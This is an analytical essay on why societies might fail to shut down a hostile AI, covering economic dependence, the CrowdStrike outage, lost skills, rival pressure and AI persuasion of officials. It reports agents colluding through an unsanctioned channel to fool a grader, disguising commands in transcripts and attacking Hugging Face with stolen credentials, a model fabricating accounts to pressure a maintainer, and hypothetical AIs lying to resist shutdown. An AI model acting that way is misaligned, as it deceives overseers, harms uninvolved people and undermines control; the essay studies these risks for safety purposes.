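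Many people who never use AI also have a stake in it. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that construction jobs connected to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction as a whole. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Lichtenberg reports that total US employment fell slightly in November 2026, while work on data centres was still growing. A two-day shutdown would hardly affect these jobs, but a president considering an indefinite one would hear many warnings about losing them.

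### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike created a natural experiment in losing a shared service. The update was for Falcon, software that protects large organisations' computers from attack, and it crashed the Windows machines that installed it. Neowin, a technology news site, reported that CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

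By then it had reached 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). But those machines were in important places. CrowdStrike had only about 15% of its market but worked with 298 of the 500 largest US companies, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The outage disrupted every airline among the 500 and about three-quarters of the top banks and healthcare organisations. Someone who knew only the share of computers running Falcon would have badly underestimated the damage, and the share of businesses using AI could mislead people in the same way.

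The $5.4 billion estimate comes from *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, an analysis by the cyber insurer Parametrix, and covers direct losses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. Parametrix's chief executive thought worldwide losses could reach $15 billion.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao et al., 2025) measured the outage's effect on hospitals by repeatedly checking whether their online systems responded. It found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Connections to patient record systems failed 128 times that day, compared with about six times a day over the previous two weeks. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly involved patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The study could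 not determine whether staff worked around the failures or whether any patients were harmed.

Only 21% of the software and IT services companies in Parametrix's analysis had outages, mainly because most of them run on Linux, which the update did not affect. Repairs at other companies were slow because technicians had to fix each crashed computer by hand.

The rule would justify deliberately causing an outage of this size, which would cost $15 billion, if the risk of a $100 trillion disaster were above 0.015%. It would justify an outage a hundred times as costly if the risk were above 1.5%. If short AI outages cost about as much, officials could justify them on fairly weak evidence.

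A shutdown to stop a hostile AI could be much harder to bear, though. Everyone wanted to end the CrowdStrike outage and knew what had caused it, and no official had to defend a decision to start it. People fighting a hostile AI might need to keep it offline for weeks while they searched for copies, without knowing when the search would end.

The people deciding on a shutdown might also have little idea of the cost beforehand. In October 2025, two automated systems at Amazon's cloud business tried to update the same data at once, causing an outage of up to 12 hours that affected more than 70,000 organisations. The analytics firm CyberCube put the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, according to the Actuarial Review. The upper figure is about 15 times the lower one, even though the outage was already over. The cost of a planned shutdown would also be hard to estimate, so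 its opponents will easily find a frightening figure to cite.

### Forgetting how to work without AI

People can fill in for an AI only if they still know how to do its work. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computer systems, and that working without them is associated with more medical errors. Most hospital staff at least know how medicine works without the software, but that might stop being true if AI took over more of the judgement as well as the record-keeping.

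Lost skills make long shutdowns especially harmful. If a hospital receives 200 scans a day but has kept only enough radiologists to read 100 without AI, it will have 1,000 unread scans after 10 days offline, and patients will have waited a total of about 5,000 days. After 30 days it will have 3,000 unread scans, and patients will have waited about 45,000 days. A shutdown three times as long therefore causes nine times as much waiting. Training more radiologists takes years, so the hospital could not solve the problem by hiring during an emergency.

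The evidence that people dislike working without AI is stronger than the evidence that they can't. METR (2026) reported trouble with an experiment measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which made the results unreliable. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. The developers who refused may well have been able to code without AI if they had to.

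Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises an earlier study of how the ban affected Italian users of GitHub, a site where developers share code. Losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers did better without it. But the study covered only a short period, and these developers had learned to program before ChatGPT existed. A ban today would take away AI that does far more of the work, and a ban in a few years would also affect people who had never worked without AI.

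### Rivals who keep going

A company or country that shuts down its AI may lose ground to others that don't. *Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team that studies each recommended trade before making it, while the other follows the AI blindly. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

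The example assumes the AI is reliable. A firm that checked nothing could go bankrupt on one terrible trade, and its rivals would learn from that. But a hostile AI waiting for a better opportunity would have good reason to trade well, so the careless firm would look wise until humans could no longer stop the AI.

The same pressure can raise the threshold for a shutdown. Suppose a country could shut down its AI for $50 billion if its rivals did too, but would lose a further $5 trillion in trade and military advantage if it acted alone. Suppose also that acting alone would remove only half the danger, because a rival runs the same model. The risk would have to be above

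$5.05 trillion ÷ (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 10.1%,

about 200 times the threshold for acting together. An agreement to shut down together would therefore be extremely valuable. But each country would want proof that the other had really stopped, and checking could take longer than they had.

Rivalry can also favour shutting an AI down. If the danger came from one company's model, its competitors would gain customers from a shutdown and might lobby for one. They would have less reason to do so if they expected the government to shut down their own models next.

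### Using AI to oversee AI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how dependent investigators already are on AI. It began when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible.

Some of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July.

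Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing. This work led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records that would show how the scoring worked. They also learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this trick.

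Greenblatt and two investigators from METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, which was too much for them to read. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 worth of computing. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to check.

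The AI analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an analyst's report did not make clear that an agent in the attack had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the report might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the code.

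GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the suspects, since it ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They still thought that without AI, the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

Hugging Face also needed AI to respond to an intrusion. AI helped the company detect the intrusion and then read more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

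If people suspect the AI they use for oversight, they can switch it off and investigate much more slowly, or keep using it and risk believing a false report. OpenAI deactivated the research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, a model it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was using, stayed available and helped with the investigation. OpenAI had more reason to deactivate the research model than Sol, but it also lost much less by doing so.

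A dishonest analyst could change a decision about a shutdown. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is hostile, and that a hostile model would certainly cause a disaster if it kept running. They ask another AI to investigate. An honest analyst would mistakenly clear a hostile model 20% of the time, and would correctly clear a harmless one 90% of the time. If it clears the model, the chance that the model is hostile falls to

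(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the analyst would cover for a hostile model. The analyst would then clear a hostile model 60% of the time, and a model it cleared would have about a 6.9% chance of being hostile. If a shutdown is worthwhile when that chance is above 5%, officials who assumed the analyst was honest would leave the model running when they should have shut it down.

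### "We can just shut it down"

*Takeover Not Required*, which gives its author's views and not those of MIRI as a whole, argues that the first AI powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably already be running much of the economy, without having seized anything. This is because people give the most work to the most capable AI they can get, since it earns the most money or saves the most lives. It adds that people will get used to each improvement. If AI helps a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, removing it will look like killing 100 patients a week, even though saving 100 was normal not long ago.

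The essay then describes a hypothetical case in which researchers discover a threat to humanity that can be averted by turning off the internet for three days. It argues that this would be physically possible but would not happen, because no authority or group of experts has the trust of every political faction and every major power. Opponents could also point to the real harm that outages cause, such as the roughly 700 deaths that the essay attributes to the 2021 Texas power failures.

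When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the expense and the danger, and President Hoover settled for asking people to dim their lights for one minute. This is weaker evidence than it seems because a tribute averts no disaster. L is therefore close to zero, and even a small expense or risk outweighs it. The essay accepts that people would have a stronger motive in an emergency, but argues that they would first have to agree that there was one.

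*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary incentives could gradually erode human influence over the main systems of society, even without a hostile AI or any single great advance in AI, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe. For example, a government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies might be less responsive to workers who wanted AI restricted. This affects the chance of a shutdown because C and L depend on who estimates them. If officials mainly answered to the owners of AI systems, they would give the owners' losses more weight than the public's safety, and a shutdown that was good for most people might not seem worthwhile to anyone able to order it.

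*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans slowly lose power. Progress might well be interrupted, because mass unemployment or a terrible accident could turn voters against AI while their votes still counted. A government that had been reluctant to order a shutdown might then be eager to order one.

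### Falling back on something else

The hospital example makes the loss from a shutdown look larger than it has to be, because it compares the newest AI with no AI at all. If last year's model would save 180 lives a week, withdrawing the new one that saves 200 would lead to 20 more deaths a week instead of 100. In general, C is the difference between the benefit the AI provides and the benefit the best available substitute would provide.

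When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online (Fortune, 2026), so customers had a substitute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. That is mild disruption compared with grounded flights and hospitals without patient records, but the models were so new that few customers could have depended on them.

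A substitute also has to be trustworthy, which may mean using a rival company's model, but the rival might not have enough computers. If a model with 40% of the market disappeared overnight and all its users moved to other models, those models would have to handle about two-thirds more work. Hospitals and power companies could get priority, but someone would have to decide which users qualify.

Organisations can prepare for this, as many already do for cloud failures. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) notes that applications designed to run in several regions can keep working when a data centre fails. Running the same AI in several regions would not help if the model were hostile, though, because every copy would have the same weights. Hugging Face gives defenders more relevant advice, which is to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines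 before an incident. Vetting a second model and keeping it ready costs money, so a company that does this may lose business to a cheaper competitor. Governments could remove that disadvantage by requiring every provider of an essential service to have a fallback.

### The lockdowns of 2020

Societies have sometimes accepted enormous costs to avert a danger. In the spring of 2020 governments closed schools, shops and borders and told billions of people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. World output fell by about 3% that year instead of growing by about 3%, as forecasters had expected, a shortfall of roughly $5 trillion. Lockdowns caused only part of this, since many people would have stayed at home anyway. In the invented example, a shutdown that cost this much would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 5%.

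The Covid-19 lockdowns are strong evidence against the claim that a costly shutdown requires a worldwide consensus. No global authority ordered them, and people argued fiercely about them from the start. Most governments still acted within a few weeks of one another, largely because they followed their neighbours' example, while Sweden kept much of its society open.

But a country that locked down protected its own people even if others did not, whereas an AI with copies abroad could survive one country's shutdown. Governments also had much clearer evidence than a hidden AI would give them. By the time most of them acted, patients were filling the hospitals of northern Italy and the deaths were on the news. Lockdowns were also easier to bear because people could work, shop and attend school online, which would be impossible if the emergency measure were to turn off the internet.

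## How persuasion makes a shutdown less likely

Unlike a virus, an AI could argue with the people deciding whether to shut it down. Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether honest or dishonest. It can make a shutdown seem less worthwhile under the earlier rule by lowering officials' estimate of the danger and raising their estimate of the cost, even if the real danger and cost stay the same.

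### Whom an AI would have to persuade

The decision to shut down an AI may start with a few engineers and end with a head of government. The AI could try to influence anyone involved.

| Who | What the AI might persuade them of | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The suspicious log entries come from an ordinary bug | They never report the problem |
| Executives | The model is safe, and withdrawing it would ruin the company | They wait for more evidence |
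| Officials | A shutdown would do more harm than the AI | They choose a measure too mild to work |
| The public | The accusations are a pretext for taking away something useful | Leaders fear losing votes |
| Developers of the next model | The present model deserves more trust than its successor | They keep it running and let it help train the successor |

The AI could mislead people using only true statements. For example, it could tell a minister that a shutdown would disrupt hospitals, without mentioning that it had corrupted the monitoring software.

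Larsen considered how a hostile AI might attempt a takeover before it surpassed top human experts, and found a bioweapon the most compelling route. A commenter thought persuasion would be easier. With a bioweapon, the AI would have to build it unnoticed and then keep a group of human followers alive while civilisation collapsed, whereas with persuasion it would mainly have to get its company or government to trust it more than future models. The commenter thought that two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had already won a little of this kind of loyalty without really trying.

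### Delay may be enough

An AI that is already running does not have to convince anyone that it is safe. It also benefits if people ask for another week of tests or argue about whose decision it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that five people must all approve a shutdown and that each has a 90% chance of doing so in time. If they decide independently, the chance that all five approve is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

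If the AI lowers each person's chance of approving the shutdown from 90% to 80%, the chance that all five approve is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each of them would still probably approve, so someone who interviewed them separately might think the AI had achieved little. This calculation treats their decisions as independent, but colleagues influence one another. They may reassure someone who is wavering, but one respected person's doubts can also spread to the others.

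Companies and governments can make delay a disadvantage for the AI by agreeing on a rule in advance. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious agents already does this on a small scale. Suppose a pause starts automatically and all five people must agree to end it. If each has an independent 30% chance of wrongly agreeing, the AI's chance of getting back online is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Raising each person's chance to 40% increases the AI's chance to only about 1%.

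Such a rule is only as reliable as its trigger. An AI could persuade people that the evidence falls just short of the trigger, or argue during a year without incidents that the rule is too burdensome to keep.

### How AI compares with human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

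| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, AI also converted more of the participants who initially disagreed with the policy. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

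The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The researchers then coached the debaters for eight hours, letting them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

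This suggests an easy precaution, which is to limit an AI's case for staying online to one page and present it beside one page from its critics. The AI would probably lose much of its advantage. The experiment didn't involve official briefings, though, so it is only an educated guess that the precaution would work for them.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Four models increased the share of people who supported making illegal immigrants eligible for cheaper in-state college tuition by an average of about 20 percentage points. A video of a human advocate increased it by 13.5 points. The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns, so some of the AI's lead may come from holding people's attention for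 longer.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Chen and colleagues found that whether telling a model to use facts and evidence helps depends on the model. The same instruction reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from about 17 points to 13.

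A model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive on average, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a program to predict which of a dozen replies would most change someone's mind. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A developer could therefore make a model much more persuasive in a routine update, perhaps without intending to, and testers would miss this if they tested only new or larger models.

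The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Participants seem to have been very poor at noticing these errors. In the comparison with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many false claims a persuader made and whether people thought it had lied.

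Lying may not help much in an ordinary argument. Telling one model to use made-up information increased its false claims without making it more persuasive. A hostile AI might do better to be accurate about nearly everything and lie only about the few facts that would expose it.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people held short debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 could tailor its arguments to the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants moved towards agreeing with their opponent were 81% higher in those debates than in debates with a person who lacked this information. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than the human about 64% of the time.

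The researchers originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the personal information than without it. But in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error, and the corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). In the much larger British study, personalisation added less than half a point on average. Simple facts about a person therefore seem to help only a little. An AI that had read a minister's correspondence for two years would know much more about her, possibly including which colleagues she trusts.

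### What happens when people catch it lying

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested honest and dishonest persuasion separately. Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Participants chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, but when Claude argued for wrong answers, only 55% of answers were correct.

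Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. The lead started at about 13 points, and Claude's success rate then fell by about one point per question. This seems to be partly because people caught Claude misleading them. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer and a participant had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders had no similar loss of trust. People also trusted DeepSeek v3 less after catching it, though it was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall.

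People can therefore learn to distrust an AI, at least when it misleads them often and they know enough to notice. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A hostile AI that lied to an official once in a thousand answers, on a subject that only specialists understand, would give her far fewer chances to learn to distrust it.

### From a changed opinion to a decision

The effects of a single conversation fade. In the 2025 British study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Fading matters less in an emergency that lasts a few days, because the AI could talk to the same officials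 again the next morning. The experiments do not show whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or make people tired of the argument.

An AI that is good at changing opinions is not necessarily good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after a conversation of about seven minutes. In two experiments, AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

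Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. If the same is true of shutdowns, an AI could look for users, investors and politicians who already disliked the idea of a shutdown and encourage them to write letters, go to court or threaten to resign. It would not need to change the minds of people who feared it.

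AI can also persuade people to give up small sums of money. When participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while AI increased them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new bonus and could detect neither effect.

An official deciding on a shutdown has much more at stake than a pound. She will usually have advisers, opponents who argue back and some time to think, whereas participants in most of these experiments heard from only one side. A brief argument is unlikely to move someone who has seen proof that the AI is sabotaging a power grid, but it could well matter to someone close to undecided. If she would order a shutdown at a 10% risk of disaster, an AI that lowered her estimate from 12% to 9% would change her decision,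 while lowering it from 60% to 50% would not. The AI's influence is therefore probably greatest early on, when there is still little evidence.

### An adviser that is usually right

The people in these experiments had no history with the AI, but a minister might have relied on her AI adviser for years. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on AI in government, describes a hypothetical politician who once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill and saw her state spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later, the AI falsely tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her.

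The AI has made the claim seem well supported. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank report fabricated by the AI criticises his record, and letters from voters, some of them also fabricated, demand something he told her to ignore. The AI made sure she saw the genuine evidence too. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest arguments it can find. She has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the hundreds of surprising but true things the AI has told her.

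The essay predicts that an AI will get most people to do things that are slightly crazy by today's standards, though not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. They will go along mainly because trusting the AI has served them so well. People who check everything may also lose out to rivals who do not, as with the two investment firms.

One critic asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince leaders of that human advisers could not. Leaders already deal with flatterers, lobbyists and ambitious deputies, and often hear from several who disagree with each other. The critic expected AI to be much more dangerous only if the world became so hard to understand that leaders had to defer to their advisers on nearly everything. They also expected developers to control what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. But a company that wants to keep selling its model might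 be happy for it to reassure people, and a hostile model might not follow the company's instructions.

Independent advice protects officials only if it really is independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that they think there is a 50% chance that a model is hostile, and that a favourable report is three times as likely if the model is harmless. Six independent favourable reports would reduce the odds that it is hostile from 1:1 to

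1:3⁶ = 1:729,

or a probability of about 0.1%. If all six reports rely on the same AI's analysis, they are worth only one report. The odds are then 1:3, and the probability that the model is hostile is still 25%. Before counting the reports, officials should find out which systems helped to write them.

The essay suggests several defences. Governments could use different AIs with conflicting goals and place them where they can catch one another's lies. They could avoid giving one AI a large memory shared across departments, which would make it harder for copies to coordinate their stories. Outside researchers could test whether models are truthful and publicise the results when they are not. These defences might still fail if the AIs collude, or if an official who sees two AIs contradict each other chooses the one she likes better.

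People making the final decision could also avoid the suspect AI. A small group could work from original records, talk to engineers in person and use no messages or summaries that the AI might have altered. This works best if the group forms before an emergency, so that nobody has to justify excluding a popular adviser during one. A serious drawback is that people may need AI to read the records at all, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. The AI could also still influence everyone the group reports to.

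### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

A model can win allies without trying to stay online. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying subscribers. GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style, and some users had become attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a more practical complaint, that the change disrupted how some people worked.

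*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and 6% expressed both. Many users also objected on principle to losing their choice of model. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, studied 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Both papers studied only people who posted about the model, who were probably much more attached to it than the average user.

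OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o was partial and temporary. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that in September 2025 OpenAI announced it could send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 the company said it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day, according to OpenAI (2026), though that is still several hundred thousand people on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth, and that it had since made newer models friendlier. Business customers could use GPT-4o in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

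Software developers could still build on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), that access will end on 14 January 2027. This is about 17 months after OpenAI first tried to withdraw the model from ChatGPT.

The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after OpenAI stopped running the model. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a proposal by one supporter, published in October 2026, that OpenAI release the model's weights so that people could keep it. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. GPT-4o is far too weak for this to risk a takeover. But if a company released the weights of a hostile and much more capable model, it could no longer withdraw that model. The people asking for the weights might sincerely believe that they were saving a friend.

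OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-4o was plotting against anyone, so the company gave up little by restoring it. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a company would do if it believed a model was dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two popular models within hours because the government ordered it to. But the GPT-4o case does show that users can get a company to reverse a decision within days, even without encouragement from the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to resist its withdrawal. A hostile model could encourage this resistance deliberately, for example by telling millions of lonely people that the company wanted to kill it.

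Naito thinks that users' attachment to a model can quickly reduce a company's opportunity to intervene after release. He recommends introducing changes in stages, briefly keeping the old and new models available together, and measuring how attached users are. This should make ordinary retirements easier, but with a hostile model the overlap would be dangerous because it would give the model more time to act. Companies could instead offer a vetted alternative with a similar manner before they have any reason to withdraw the original.

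### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity task, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The institute reported in October 2026 that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

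When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A model's answers to moral questions may therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat people who stand in its way. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they think a situation is real.

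This case shows that a model can invent supporters on its own initiative, though nothing in it suggests that the model was trying to prevent its own shutdown. People often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it, so an AI could try to sway an official by flooding her office with messages from invented voters. Checking identities and giving more weight to people she can meet in person would help, but neither would protect her from pressure by real voters whom the AI had persuaded.

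### Could an AI persuade people of almost anything?

Yudkowsky tested an early version of this question in 2002 with a game called the AI-box experiment. He played an AI confined to a computer, and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win simply by refusing. The first two gatekeepers had said beforehand that no AI could persuade them to release it, but both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

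Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers. Five games against volunteers are also weak evidence of how officials would respond to a real danger. But in one respect the game was harder for the AI than a real shutdown decision would be, because the gatekeeper had to act for the AI to win, whereas a deployed AI can win if officials do nothing.

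Persuasion can also do damage without an escaped AI. In a 2020 essay on persuasion tools, Kokotajlo expected companies and political groups to use AI to find out which messages work, choose what people read and talk to them directly. Each group would have a reason to use these tools because its rivals did. Public debate could therefore become hopelessly tribal long before any AI was generally smarter than humans.

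Larsen and Lifland, colleagues at the AI Futures Project, disagree about how far an AI's persuasion could go. Larsen expects AI to become wildly superhuman within a few months of surpassing the best humans at everything. His best guess is that it would then gain enough political power to do, in effect, whatever it wanted, which is more than it achieves in the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland thinks the AI would be at least somewhat better than the best politicians in history, and probably much better, but he considers "whatever it wanted" a very high bar. He finds it plausible that an AI with months rather than many years could only get people to do things they would not have strongly opposed anyway. He puts more weight on this more limited influence, without firmly rejecting Larsen's view.

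The petition experiments fit Lifland's view better, because AI most affected the behaviour of people who already agreed with the cause. But the experiments tested much weaker persuaders than he and Larsen have in mind, and the actions requested took only a few minutes.

The difference between the two may matter less for a shutdown than it seems. If Lifland is right, an AI might never persuade a government to hand over its army, but it could still persuade officials to postpone a shutdown. Few officials are strongly against waiting another week for better evidence, especially if their hospitals depend on the AI.

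An AI might not need to be much better at persuasion than humans are. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on LessWrong, argues that 20th-century dictators had enough power to make their subjects build whatever infrastructure a war required. That much power would be enough for an AI that wanted people to build the machines that would replace them, and modern surveillance would make it easier to keep them obedient. One objection is that nobody could reliably repeat the dictators' success, because they were lucky to live at the right moment. The post accepts that luck played a part but denies that it was the whole explanation.

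Sceptics put much more weight on luck. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, and it is hard to find anyone who did so repeatedly in very different countries or periods. Even hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work. A more sceptical passage accompanying *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that evolution has probably optimised human minds much more heavily for persuasion than for mathematics, so AI might surpass humans at mathematics long before it does at persuasion.

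The debaters' defeat makes a long delay look less likely, at least for persuasion by text. It also partly supports the sceptics, because the AI won by writing more and faster, and only tied when it had to write like a human. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments did better than the unrestricted AI. However, they included no heads of government, and the researchers note that experienced politicians or negotiators might do better, as might anyone the listener already knows and trusts.

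Which defences are worth relying on depends on how far an AI's persuasion could surpass a human's. Limiting the AI to short written arguments, consulting rival advisers and practising spotting lies could be enough against an AI that is only somewhat better than a champion debater. These defences would probably fail against the AI that Larsen expects, since it could find the most effective arguments within any format. An automatic pause would work better if it took effect before anyone could discuss it with the AI. People would still have to resist the AI's arguments for ending the pause, which might come from colleagues who had talked to it the week before.

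## How reliance and persuasion could combine over time

People who rely on an AI give it more chances to persuade them, and they give it more work as they come to trust it. This feedback could make the AI takeover-capable even if its technical skill never improved.

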